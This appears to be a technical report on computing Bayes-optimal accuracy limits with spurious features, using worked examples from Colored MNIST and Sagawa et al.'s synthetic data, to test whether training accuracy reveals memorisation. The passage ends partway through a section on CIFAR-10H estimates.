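# Bayes-optimal error with spurious correlations, and how training accuracy can reveal memorisation

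## Background: the lowest possible error, spurious features and memorisation

The Bayes error of a classification problem is the lowest expected error of any rule that predicts the label from the given inputs. It is usually above zero, because the inputs seldom determine the label completely. One minus the Bayes error is therefore the highest expected accuracy a general rule can reach, and a model whose training accuracy is clearly above this limit must have fitted the labels of individual examples, which is a form of memorisation. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be in later data. While the correlation holds, the feature can raise the limit. Someone who leaves it out of the calculation may therefore set the limit too low and mistake a model's use of the feature for memorisation.

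### Labels that the inputs do not settle

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cow" or "camel". Training adjusts the classifier's parameters so that its answers match the labels in a training set of examples. Training accuracy is the share of those examples that the trained classifier labels correctly, and held-out accuracy is the same measure on examples not used in training.

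Deep networks can be much more accurate on training data than on test data. Feldman (2019) reports in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that their training accuracy on image and text data was typically 95–100%, even where their test accuracy was often only 50–80%. Similar networks reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when every label is replaced with a random one.

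Some errors on new examples come from having too few training examples, but others would remain with any number of them. A photograph may be too blurred to tell a cow from a camel, an annotator may have clicked the wrong button, and two patients with identical test results may have different illnesses. If 70 of every 100 patients with a certain set of results have illness A and 30 have illness B, a rule based on the results alone has to give all 100 the same diagnosis. The best choice is A, which is wrong for 30 of them.

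### The Bayes error

Take two classes, positive and negative, and write p(x) for the probability that an example with input x is positive. A rule that answers "positive" at x errs with probability 1 − p(x), and a rule that answers "negative" errs with probability p(x). The better answer therefore errs with probability min(p(x), 1 − p(x)). Averaging over all inputs gives

Bayes error = E[min(p(X), 1 − p(X))].

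Bayes accuracy is one minus the Bayes error. With more than two classes, the best prediction at x is the most probable class, and the error at x is one minus the probability of that class. The formula does not depend on the learning method, so a larger network or a longer training run does not change the Bayes error.

Suppose that half of all photographs show cows and half show camels, and that the classifier receives a single bit: whether the background is grass or sand. Cows are on grass in 90% of their photographs, and camels are on sand in 90% of theirs. The probability of a cow is then 0.9 on grass and 0.1 on sand. On either background the less likely animal has probability 0.1, so the Bayes error is 10%. Comparing the only four possible rules confirms this. Answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand is wrong 10% of the time, the reverse is wrong 90% of the time, and always answering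 "cow" or always answering "camel" is wrong 50% of the time.

The Bayes error can be below 10% even when the background matches the animal in 90% of photographs. Suppose 95 of every 100 photographs show cows and the other 5 show camels, with the same 90% match for each animal. About 9.5 cows and 4.5 camels then stand on sand, so even a photograph with sand is more likely to show a cow. The best rule is to answer "cow" whatever the background, which is wrong 5% of the time.

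### Core, spurious and example-specific features

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced *Invariant Risk Minimization* with a thought experiment about cows and camels. A network trained on pictures of cows in green pastures and camels in deserts fails on cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to classify landscapes. The animal's shape is a core feature, meaning that its relation to the label holds both in training and in later use. The landscape is a spurious feature. As a working criterion, Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. A model that relies on a spurious correlation has learned a shortcut.

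The failure also occurs outside thought experiments. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a commercial image tagger labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture with 0.99 confidence but missed cows on a beach. They also trained a network on wildlife photographs from fixed, automatically triggered cameras. It misclassified 19% of held-out photographs from familiar camera locations and 41% of those from new ones. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not account for the difference. Cropping the pictures to the animals cut the errors to 8% and 20%, which suggests that the wider scenery is only part of the cause. Testing only on familiar locations would not have revealed the problem, because those photographs shared the training set's backgrounds.

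*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) uses a small mathematical model in which each input has three parts: a core feature that depends on the label, a spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 50% of the time at test, and a block of random numbers unrelated to either feature. In a photograph, these random, example-specific features might be sensor noise or the position of a pebble. They carry no information about the label, so including them changes neither p(x) nor the Bayes error.

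When the only input is a bit recording the background, a model must treat all photographs with grass backgrounds alike. However flexible it is, it gets the exceptions wrong, such as camels on grass. If each photograph also comes with hundreds of random numbers, a flexible model can use them to tell the photographs apart and give a particular camel on grass its own answer.

A training example is a majority example if its spurious feature agrees with the label, and a minority example if it disagrees. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, made a group for each combination of label and spurious feature and recorded the worst-group error, the highest error in any group. One task was to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of faces, where hair colour correlates with gender. They weighted training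 so that small groups counted as much as large ones. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% on test data. The widest networks fitted every training example but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in the test data.

### Three limits

Bayes error depends on the distribution and the inputs, so the task of telling cows from camels has no single Bayes error. With balanced classes, the background alone allows 90% accuracy if it matches the animal in 90% of pictures, and 50% if both animals appear equally often on each background. Arjovsky and colleagues imagined two countries, with cows on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% from the other. If camels appear on their usual background at the same rates, the background allows 80% accuracy in the first country, 90% in the second, and 85% on an equal mixture.

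For a given training distribution it helps to name three figures:

- The all-features limit is the Bayes accuracy when a rule may use core and spurious features together.
- The core-only limit is the Bayes accuracy when a rule may use only the core features.
- The spurious-only limit is the Bayes accuracy when a rule may use only the spurious features.

The all-features limit is at least as high as the other two, because a rule with more inputs can ignore some of them. The difference can be large. Arjovsky and colleagues gave an example in which Y is a number rather than a class, so squared error replaces the error rate. Y is a core variable X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and a spurious variable X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. With σ² = 10, the best prediction from X₁ alone has an expected squared error of 10, while the best prediction from both variables has 10/11, or about 0.9. If X₂ later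 takes a huge value unrelated to Y, the prediction from both variables will be far off, while the prediction from X₁ alone will be as good as before.

A test for memorisation needs to compare training accuracy with the all-features limit, because a model can exceed the core-only limit by using spurious features. If photographs are so blurred that the animal's shape gives the right answer only 80% of the time, but the background matches the label 90% of the time, a model that relies on the background scores 90% in training. That is ten points above the core-only limit, even though the model has memorised nothing. It will do badly on photographs taken on beaches, but because of its reliance on the background rather than memorisation.

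### Memorisation and the simplest form of the test

Feldman gave what he believed to be the first formal definition of memorising a label. For a training example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the memorisation score is

mem(i) = P[the model predicts yᵢ at xᵢ, trained with i] − P[the same, trained without i].

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the initial parameters. *SoK* (2023), a survey of the field, calls the same notion self-influence, the effect of a sample on its own correct prediction.

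Suppose a model classifies photographs by their background and memorises the exceptions. It labels a particular camel on grass "camel" only if that photograph was in its training set, and "cow" otherwise, so the photograph's memorisation score is close to 1. It labels an ordinary cow on grass "cow" in either case, so that photograph's score is close to 0. If one photograph in ten is an exception, the average score is about 0.1, which is also the gap between the model's 100% training accuracy and 90% held-out accuracy. Feldman observed that, in general, the average memorisation score equals this gap in expectation.

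In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated that measuring each example's memorisation score by removing examples one at a time would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000. Instead, they trained on random subsets containing 70% of the data, with 2,000 runs for ImageNet, and compared the runs that included an example with those that left it out. About 32% of the ImageNet examples scored 0.3 or more. These high-scoring examples were a mixture of mislabelled pictures, outliers and correctly labelled but unusual pictures, so memorisation is not limited to wrong labels.

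Some authors use "memorisation" informally, in a broader sense than Feldman, whose score measures how a single label affects the prediction for its own example. Sagawa and colleagues applied the word to networks that fit minority examples through patterns that do not generalise. *Uncovering memorization effect in the presence of spurious correlations*, by You, Dai and colleagues, applied it to models that are accurate on minority examples in training but not in testing.

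The Bayes error can be used to check a model for memorisation without retraining it. A rule chosen before the training set is drawn has the same expected accuracy on that set as on the whole distribution, and this cannot exceed the all-features limit. Excess accuracy is training accuracy minus this limit, and a clear excess must come from fitting individual labels. With 1,000 photographs and a limit of 90%, the best rule gets 900 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. A model that gets 990 right is more than nine standard deviations above that average, which is too far to be explained by chance.

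Random label noise gives the clearest cases of memorisation. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), ResNet18, a standard image network, came close to 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, at every rate of label corruption tested. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, no general rule is expected to match more than 80% of the labels.

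In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained small networks on handwritten digits with some labels corrupted. They measured how much a network's predictions reveal about the noisy labels once the true class is known. On the training set, this quantity rose as the network fitted more of the corrupted labels. On held-out digits with freshly drawn noise, it stayed near zero, as expected if the noise contains no pattern that generalises. They also noted that a wrong prediction can match a wrong label by chance, so a single match is weak evidence of memorisation.

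Training accuracy above the limit can reveal memorisation, but accuracy at or below it does not rule memorisation out. In Bayat and colleagues' example, the core feature identifies the animal almost perfectly, so the limit for a model using all features is close to 100%. A model that follows the background and memorises every exception then does not exceed this limit. Memorisation can also go undetected with a lower limit, such as 90%. If 100 of 1,000 photographs are exceptions, a model could memorise 50 of them, get the other 50 and 50 ordinary photographs wrong, and score exactly 90%.

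### Two meanings of "Bayes-optimal"

Everything so far assumes that the best rule can use full knowledge of the distribution. Statistical physicists who study learning often use "Bayes-optimal" to mean the lowest error attainable after seeing n examples, when the learner knows how probable each possible rule is but not which one is true. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) defines it this way, as a minimum over all estimators built from the training data. The subtitle of *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) uses the words "Bayes error" for it.

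The Bayes error can be much lower than the best error attainable from a limited training set. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, studied data in which a hidden linear rule sets most labels and a coin toss sets the rest. When coin tosses set 10% of the labels, half of those match the rule by chance, so the Bayes error is 5%. With about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, however, the lowest attainable error is 20.08% on labels set entirely by the rule, or about 23% on labels with the same noise. More examples reduce the 20.08% towards zero but don't change the Bayes error. The attainable error doesn't limit how accurate a model can be on its training data without memorisation, because the hidden rule itself would match about 95% of those labels.

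A learner that is optimal in the physicists' sense can also have a training error below the Bayes error. Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, analysed linear regression with at least as many coefficients as examples. A predictor that does not overfit has a squared training error equal to the noise variance σ². When the true values follow independent normal distributions with variance 1, the estimator that predicts new data best has a training error of σ⁴/(1 + σ²). At σ² = 0.1 that is about 0.009, an eleventh of the noise variance.

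## Computing the limit when the data-generating process is known

Researchers who build a synthetic dataset know how its labels and features are generated, so they can calculate its Bayes error instead of estimating it. The papers cited below publish the settings of their data, but most don't publish the limits. The limits and error rates given here were therefore calculated for this report from those settings, unless a source is cited.

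The calculation has four steps:

1. Write down the joint probability P(x, y) of every input x and label y in the training distribution.
2. For each input, divide by the total probability P(x). This gives the posterior, which is the probability of each label given that input.
3. Take the largest posterior at each input.
4. Average these values over all inputs, weighting each by P(x).

Step 2 divides by P(x) and step 4 multiplies by it again, so for discrete features the whole calculation shortens to

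Bayes accuracy = Σₓ max_y P(x, y).

If a table gives the joint probability of each input (row) and label (column), the accuracy limit is the sum of the largest entry in each row. A table with a row for each combination of core and spurious features gives the all-features limit. Adding together the rows that differ only in the spurious feature gives the table for the core-only limit.

The probabilities in the table have to come from the data-generating process, not from counts in the training set. If someone fills in the table by counting training examples and includes example-specific features, such as the exact pixels, nearly every row contains a single example with a single label, and the accuracy limit comes out at 100%. Random example-specific features don't affect the Bayes error, so the table can leave them out.

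### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into Colored MNIST, a two-class problem with colour as a spurious feature. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9, and flipped it with probability 25% to get the final label. They then copied the final label, randomly flipped the copy, and coloured the digit red if the result was 1 and green if it was 0. The probability of flipping the copy depended on the image's environment, or batch of data. It was 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

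The digit's shape is the core feature, since it agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour is the spurious feature, since it agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of the images in the two training environments but in only 10% of the test images.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced this problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Each bit is a copy of the label with random errors, and the two sets of errors are independent. If the two training environments are the same size, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled images. About half the MNIST digits fall in each class, so the calculation can treat the classes as balanced. For example, a green digit from 0 to 4 with label 0 has probability 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.31875.

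| Digit | Colour | Probability with label 0 | Probability with label 1 | Best answer | Posterior of best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | green | 0.31875 | 0.01875 | 0 | 0.944 |
| 0–4 | red | 0.05625 | 0.10625 | 1 | 0.654 |
| 5–9 | green | 0.10625 | 0.05625 | 0 | 0.654 |
| 5–9 | red | 0.01875 | 0.31875 | 1 | 0.944 |

The larger entries add up to 0.85, so the all-features limit is 85%. Shape and colour point to the same label in 67.5% of images, where the best answer is right with probability 0.944. In the other 32.5% they point to different labels, and that probability falls to 0.654. In all four rows the best answer is the label that colour points to, so the spurious-only limit is also 85%. The core-only limit is 75%.

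The posteriors agree with a published result. Kamath and colleagues coded the labels as −1 and 1 and found the predictor that minimises squared error on the pooled training environments. Its output has absolute value 0.8889 when the cues agree and 0.3077 when they disagree, and its sign always follows colour. The best prediction under squared error is the average label, which is 2p − 1 if label 1 has posterior p. Solving for the posterior of the more probable label gives 0.944 and 0.654, as before.

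Papers usually report the core-only limit for this dataset, but the memorisation test needs the all-features limit. Arjovsky and colleagues list 75% as the accuracy of a hypothetical optimal invariant model, and Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, give 75% for an ideal model that sees only the shape. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training environments, 12.4 points above the core-only limit but only 2.4 points above the all-features limit.

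The 85% limit holds however legible the digits are. Some handwriting is ambiguous, so the shape a network can read may agree with the label slightly less than 75% of the time. But because the 25% flips are random, even a perfectly clear shape cannot make either label more than 75% likely on its own, and colour always outweighs it.

The limit depends on the order in which the process draws its variables. If the colour were a noisy copy of the preliminary label instead of the final one, it would add nothing about the final label once the digit was known, and the all-features limit would drop from 85% to 75%. Verbal descriptions can leave this order unclear. Ramé and colleagues write that green digits have a 90% chance of being in 5–9 in one training domain, which a reader could take to mean the digit itself rather than the flipped label. Their code is almost unchanged from the original, so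 they presumably used the original construction. It is safer to fill in the table from the code that generated the data than from a summary.

The label flips also keep the limit well below 100%. Ramé and colleagues ran a version of Colored MNIST without label flips, where the shape determines the label, so the all-features limit is 100%.

Pooling the two training environments is harmless, as it was for the cow and camel pictures from two countries, because following colour is the best rule in both. Pooling can lower the limit when the best rules differ. If the training set also contained an equal share of images from the test environment, colour would agree with the label only 60% of the time, and the limit would be the 75% available from shape. But if something in the image revealed its environment, a rule could predict the opposite label from colour in the third environment and reach (80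 + 90 + 90)/3, or about 86.7%. Anyone pooling data from several origins therefore has to check whether the inputs reveal their origin.

### Why the weaker of two cues never changes the answer

Shape adds nothing to the accuracy available from colour, even though shape alone is right 75% of the time. We can see why from the log-odds of label 1, which are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the posterior probability of label 1. They are positive when label 1 is more likely and negative when label 0 is.

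When the classes are balanced and the cues are independent given the label, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of label 1 as a sum of one term per cue. A cue that agrees with the label with probability a contributes +ln(a/(1 − a)) if it points to label 1 and −ln(a/(1 − a)) if it points to label 0. Shape contributes ±ln(0.75/0.25) = ±1.10 and colour contributes ±ln(0.85/0.15) = ±1.73. The total is ±2.83 when the two cues agree and ±0.64 when they disagree. It always has the same sign as the colour term, because that term is larger in magnitude.

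The all-features limit for two such cues is therefore the accuracy of the better one. Which cue is better depends on the settings. In a second example from Kamath and colleagues, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Shape is the stronger cue here, so the all-features limit is 90%, the same as the core-only limit, and a model gains no training accuracy by using colour.

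The rule fails if any of its conditions does:

- **More than two cues.** Add to Colored MNIST a second cue as reliable as shape and independent of the others given the label. Two terms of 1.10 outweigh one of 1.73, so the best rule departs from the colour when both of the other cues contradict it. The limit rises from 85% to about 88.1%.
- **Unbalanced classes.** If 70% of the labels are 1, the log-odds gain a constant term of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. When colour points to 0 and shape points to 1, the total is now +0.21, so the best answer is 1. The limit becomes 86.5%, although colour alone still allows only 85%.
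- **Cues with more than two values.** In another construction by Kamath and colleagues, two cues take the values −1, 0 and 1. At one setting of its parameter all nine combinations are equally likely, and the average label is 0.3 times the sum of the cues. Each cue alone allows 60% accuracy, but together they allow 63.3%, because one cue can decide the answer when the other is 0.
- **Cues that are not independent given the label.** In the extreme case, the label is 1 exactly when two random bits match. Each bit alone allows 50% accuracy, and the two together allow 100%.

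The table requires only the correct joint probabilities, so it is a better starting point than the shortcut whenever any of these conditions is in doubt.

### The matching limit for log loss

Networks are usually trained to reduce a loss rather than to raise accuracy directly. The usual choice in classification is log loss, which is −ln q for an example whose true label received probability q from the model. It also has a floor that no general rule can beat on average. A rule does best by reporting the true posterior at every input, and its expected loss is then the conditional entropy of the label given the input,

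H(Y | X) = −E[Σ_y P(y | X) ln P(y | X)].

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For two balanced classes and no useful input, the lowest achievable expected cross-entropy is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

For pooled Colored MNIST, the conditional entropy of the label is about 0.215 nats when colour and shape suggest the same label and 0.645 nats when they disagree. These cases make up 67.5% and 32.5% of inputs, so the lowest achievable expected cross-entropy is about 0.354 nats using both cues. It is 0.423 nats using colour alone and 0.562 nats using shape alone.

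Knowing the shape, the weaker cue, does not change the best answer, but it does change how confident a rule should be in that answer. A rule that uses only colour has to assign its answer a probability of 85% every time, whereas a rule that uses both cues can assign 94% for some images and 65% for others. This lowers the loss by about 0.068 nats without changing the accuracy. An average training loss clearly below 0.423 therefore means the model is using more than colour, and a loss clearly below 0.354 means it has fitted individual labels.

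The same is true of squared error. In the example where shape is the stronger cue, Kamath and colleagues compared the best predictor from both cues with the best predictor from shape alone. The two always give the same yes-or-no answers, but using both cues lowers half the mean squared error from 0.18 in each of the two training environments to 0.15 and 0.16.

Log loss penalises overconfidence, which accuracy ignores, but it can miss memorisation that accuracy can reveal. A model that follows the colour but always reports 99% confidence has the best possible accuracy, 85%, and an expected log loss of about 0.70, slightly worse than always reporting 50%. If it also memorised a few exceptions, its loss could stay far above the floor of 0.354. A loss above the floor is therefore no evidence that a model hasn't memorised anything.

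The floor is also more sensitive than the accuracy limit to the details of the process. If each image showed which environment it came from, a rule could weight colour differently in each environment. The floor for both cues would then fall from 0.354 to about 0.346, while the accuracy limit would stay at 85%.

### A core feature that varies continuously

Many core features are continuous. A table cannot list every value of such a feature, but the same four steps work with probability densities.

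Let the label Y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature X is normally distributed with mean μY and variance 1, so a larger μ means a clearer signal. The spurious feature A equals Y with probability ρ, which is above one half. The model receives A without noise. Given the label, X and A are independent.

The log-odds of Y = +1 are again a sum. The normal densities with means μ and −μ have the log ratio

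−(x − μ)²/2 + (x + μ)²/2 = 2μx,

which is the contribution of the core feature. The spurious feature contributes +L or −L, where L = ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)). When A = +1 the total is 2μx + L, and the best answer is +1 if x is greater than −L/2μ. Without the spurious feature, the threshold would be zero. Reading A = +1 lowers the threshold, so the core feature has to point quite strongly the other way before the rule answers −1. The case A = −1 is the mirror image.

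The error follows from the two ways of going wrong when A = +1:

- On a majority example the label is +1 and X has mean μ. The rule is wrong if X falls below the threshold, which has probability Φ(−μ − L/2μ).
- On a minority example the label is −1 and X has mean −μ. The rule is wrong if X falls above the threshold, which has probability Φ(−μ + L/2μ).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A share ρ of the examples are majority examples, so

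Bayes error = ρ Φ(−μ − L/2μ) + (1 − ρ) Φ(−μ + L/2μ).

Two special cases are useful for checking code. If ρ = 0.5, the spurious feature is uninformative, so L is zero and the error is Φ(−μ), the error from using the core feature alone. As μ shrinks towards zero, the core feature becomes uninformative and the error tends to 1 − ρ, the error from using the spurious feature alone.

### The limit for a published synthetic dataset

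Sagawa and colleagues studied spurious correlations on synthetic data that fit this formula almost exactly. Their training set has 3,000 examples, 90% of them majority examples. Each input consists of 200 numbers. The first 100 are core features, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus normal noise of variance 100. The other 100 are spurious features, each equal to a spurious attribute (+1 or −1) plus normal noise of variance 1.

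Each core number has noise with a standard deviation of 10, so its sign matches the label only about 54% of the time. Averaging all 100 numbers reduces the noise variance from 100 to 1. Sagawa and colleagues remark that, roughly speaking, the average contains all the information about the label. This is exactly true for this distribution, because the log-odds from the 100 core numbers depend only on their sum. The core features are therefore equivalent to one normal variable with μ = 1.

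The average of the spurious numbers has a standard deviation of 0.1 around +1 or −1. Its sign gives the wrong value of the attribute A less than once in 10²³ examples, so treating A as perfectly readable has a negligible effect on the computed error.

With μ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, L is 2.197 and the threshold is 1.10 from zero. The best rule misclassifies 1.8% of majority examples and 53.9% of minority examples, so the Bayes error is 0.9 × 1.8% + 0.1 × 53.9%, or about 7.0%. The lowest possible error is 15.9% with the core features alone and 10% with the spurious features alone. The log-loss floors come from averaging the entropy numerically.

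| Features available | Colored MNIST: accuracy limit | Colored MNIST: log-loss floor | Synthetic data: accuracy limit | Synthetic data: log-loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core and spurious | 85% | 0.354 | 93.0% | 0.183 |
| Spurious only | 85% | 0.423 | 90% | 0.325 |
| Core only | 75% | 0.562 | 84.1% | 0.356 |

On the synthetic data, the weaker cue raises the accuracy limit by three points because a continuous feature is sometimes much more informative than usual. The best rule goes against the spurious attribute on about 6.2% of examples, those where the core average points strongly the other way, and it is right in about three-quarters of these cases. Keeping only the sign of the core average would turn it into a binary cue with an accuracy of 84.1%. The shortcut for two binary cues would then give a limit of 90%, which is three points too low. Sorting a continuous feature into a few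 bins before making a table is therefore risky, since it can make a model look as if it had memorised when it had not.

The rule with the highest possible average accuracy misclassifies more than half of the minority examples. In a training set of 3,000, it would misclassify on average about 162 of the 300 minority examples but only 48 of the 2,700 majority examples. A high error on minority examples in new data therefore does not prove memorisation. The largest models that Sagawa and colleagues trained on these data levelled off at a worst-group test error of about 55%, close to the 54% expected from this rule.

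The imbalance grows as the spurious correlation gets stronger. One theorem by Sagawa and colleagues covers data in which at most one example in 2,001 is a minority example. At exactly that proportion, with μ = 1 and a perfectly readable spurious feature, the Bayes error is about 0.05%, and the best rule gets 99.7% of minority examples wrong. The rule makes almost no use of the core feature, because so few examples would benefit.

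For their theory, Sagawa and colleagues also used a simpler version of the data, with one core number, one spurious number and N noise numbers unrelated to the label. In the version they compared with the 200-number data, the noise in the core number has variance 1 and the noise in the spurious number has variance 0.01, so μ = 1 and A can still be read almost perfectly. If 90% of the examples are again majority examples, the limit is 93.0% whether N is 0 or 10,000.

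### Equal group weights change the limit

Sagawa and colleagues weighted each example by the inverse of its group's share of the training set, so that small groups count as much as large ones. In the weighted data, the attribute agrees with the label half the time and carries no information about the label.

Setting ρ = 0.5 in the formula gives a lowest possible weighted error of Φ(−1) = 15.9%, instead of 7.0%. The weighted all-features limit is therefore 84.1%, the same as the core-only limit. Sagawa and colleagues prove a matching result for logistic regression, a linear model trained with log loss. With one core number, one spurious number and unlimited data, the weighted loss is lowest when the model gives the spurious number a weight of zero.

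The two ways of measuring error favour different rules:

| Rule | Ordinary error | Error with equal group weights |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for ordinary error (uses both features) | 7.0% | 27.9% |
| Best rule for weighted error (uses the core feature only) | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The limit to use depends on how the training accuracy is measured, not on how the model was trained. Suppose a network trained with equal group weights has an ordinary training accuracy of 90%. This is no sign of memorisation, because the limit for ordinary accuracy is still 93.0%, and the 84.1% limit applies only to weighted accuracy. A *weighted* training accuracy of 90% would be well above what any general rule could be expected to reach. However, the weighted figure varies more by chance than the ordinary one, because only 300 minority examples carry half of the total weight.

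Subsampling, which removes majority examples until all groups are the same size, has a similar effect, but it does this by changing the training set. Even ordinary accuracy therefore has a limit of 84.1% on the remaining examples. A model that fits every remaining label exceeds the limit by 15.9 points, compared with 7.0 points on the full data. On Colored MNIST, making the groups equal would make colour uninformative and lower the limit from 85% to 75%.

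The weighted limit also bounds the worst-group error. The highest error among the four groups cannot be lower than their average, and no rule has an expected average below 15.9%. A rule that uses only the core feature has an error of 15.9% in every group, so this is the lowest worst-group error possible on these data. It is also the lowest possible in the theorem's more extreme setting, where one example in 2,001 is a minority example. For that setting, Sagawa and colleagues show that a weighted model without noise features has a worst-group error below 25% when data are plentiful.

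### Simulation when there is no formula

Small changes to the data can leave no convenient formula. Sagawa and colleagues varied the noise in the spurious features while keeping the core features fixed. If the spurious noise also has variance 100, the average s of the spurious numbers only hints at the attribute. Its contribution to the log-odds of the label becomes

ln[(ρeˢ + (1 − ρ)e⁻ˢ) / ((1 − ρ)eˢ + ρe⁻ˢ)],

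to which the core average x still adds 2x. The posterior at any one input is easy to calculate, but the average over all inputs has no simple form.

A computer can instead estimate the average by drawing many inputs from the process, calculating the posterior at each one and averaging the larger of the two class probabilities. For this noisier version, the limit is about 88.8%, between the 84.1% achievable from the core features alone and the 93.0% achievable when the attribute is perfectly readable.

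Averaging the larger posterior probability over sampled inputs takes fewer draws than also sampling labels and counting how often the more probable label is correct. On Colored MNIST, both estimates converge to 85%, but the standard deviation per draw is about 0.14 for averaging and 0.36 for counting, so averaging needs roughly a seventh as many draws for the same precision. With a million draws, even counting has a standard error below 0.04 percentage points.

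Some processes involve hidden variables, such as the position and lighting of an object in a computer-generated picture. The probability of an input given its label is then an average over all the values the hidden variables could have taken. If a simulation estimates this average from too few draws, the limit comes out too high, which hides memorisation. This happens because picking the larger of two noisy estimates favours whichever is overestimated. Suppose both labels are equally likely at some input, and a program estimates their posteriors by drawing ten labels from the true posterior. The larger share will average about 62% instead of 50%.

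Splitting the draws into two batches exposes this bias. The first batch selects the answer at each input, and the second estimates how likely that answer is to be right. This estimate is on average at or below the true limit, because the first batch sometimes selects the worse answer. The one-batch estimate is on average at or above the limit, so the two bracket it on average, and they converge as the number of draws grows.

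If even that is too difficult, the process can still generate as many fresh labelled examples as needed. Apart from sampling error, the accuracy of any fixed rule on those examples is a lower bound on the limit.

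## Estimating the limit on real data

Nobody knows the joint probabilities behind a collection of real photographs or written comments, so researchers have to estimate the accuracy limit. If the estimate is too low, ordinary learning looks like memorisation. If it is too high, the test for memorisation misses some cases but raises no false alarms. The test therefore needs an upper bound on the all-features limit.

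A trained reference model gives only a lower bound on the best possible accuracy. If a strong network gets 94% of new examples right, the best possible rule gets at least 94% right, apart from sampling error, but it might get 99%. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* that a classifier with error rate E shows only that the Bayes error lies between 0 and E. Another model with a training accuracy of 97% has beaten the reference model, but not necessarily the limit. The lower bound is still useful as a check, because any estimate of the limit below 94% must be wrong.

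Another option is to put the reference model's own probabilities into the Bayes error formula. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, tried this on four synthetic datasets whose Bayes errors they could calculate. The estimated error tended to be too low on three of them, which they attribute to overconfidence. A network that assigns 99% where the true probability is 80% makes the labels look more predictable than they are. This raises the estimated accuracy limit and so makes false positives less likely in the memorisation test, but an underconfident network would have the opposite effect.

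### Averaging soft labels

Ishida and colleagues propose an estimate that needs no trained model. Suppose that for each of n randomly chosen examples we have a soft label cᵢ, the exact probability that the example is positive given its input. The estimated Bayes error is the average probability of the less likely class:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ).

This is the Bayes error formula with a sample average in place of the expectation, so it is right on average. Ishida and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is within √(ln(2/δ)/8n) of the true Bayes error. For 95% confidence, that is 2.1 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 0.7 points with 10,000. The calculation never uses the inputs, so the number of pixels or words in each one doesn't affect this bound. A hospital could estimate the Bayes error of a diagnosis from its doctors' recorded probabilities without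 releasing any patient data.

Nobody has exact class probabilities for real data. The usual substitute is to ask m people to label each example and use the share who answer "positive". Even if every vote is an independent draw from the true posterior, this estimate of the Bayes error is too low on average, because of the same bias that affects simulations with too few draws. With a single vote, the share is always 0 or 1, so the estimate is zero whatever the true error. The bias is largest where the classes are evenly matched. With three votes, the smaller share averages 25% when its true value is 50%, and 9% when its true value is 10%.

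Having too few votes therefore makes the accuracy limit too high, which is the safe direction. How much memorisation this might hide depends on the size of the shortfall. Ushio and colleagues prove that the average shortfall is no more than the average of

p(1 − p) / (m|2p − 1|),

where p is the true probability of the positive class. If every example has a 10% chance of carrying the less likely label, 50 votes per example give a shortfall of at most 0.225 percentage points. The formula grows without limit as p approaches one half, so Ushio and colleagues cap each example's contribution at √(π/2m), or about 0.18 for 50 votes.

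They also derive a bound that requires only an upper limit on the Bayes error. Their example is CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into two, which has 10,000 test images and about 50 votes per image. They use 0.05% as the upper limit, which is the published test error of a Vision Transformer, a type of image network. The new bound on the shortfall is then 0.00276, whereas they give 0.557 for the older bound by Ishida and colleagues. The formula Ishida and colleagues printed gives about 0.415, but even that is of little use because a two-class Bayes error cannot exceed 0.5.

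In this example, however, a simpler argument gives a tighter limit than the new bound. The estimate is an average of non-negative numbers, so it cannot be below zero. If the Bayes error is at most 0.0005, the estimate therefore cannot be more than 0.0005 too low. With 50 votes per example, the new bound is tighter only when the upper limit on the Bayes error is above about 2.5%.

### A test error below the estimated Bayes error

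The votes for CIFAR-10 come from CIFAR-10H, in which between 47 and 63 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images. Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two in four ways, such as animals against artefacts, and estimated the Bayes error for each. The Vision Transformer's test error was below the estimate in all four.

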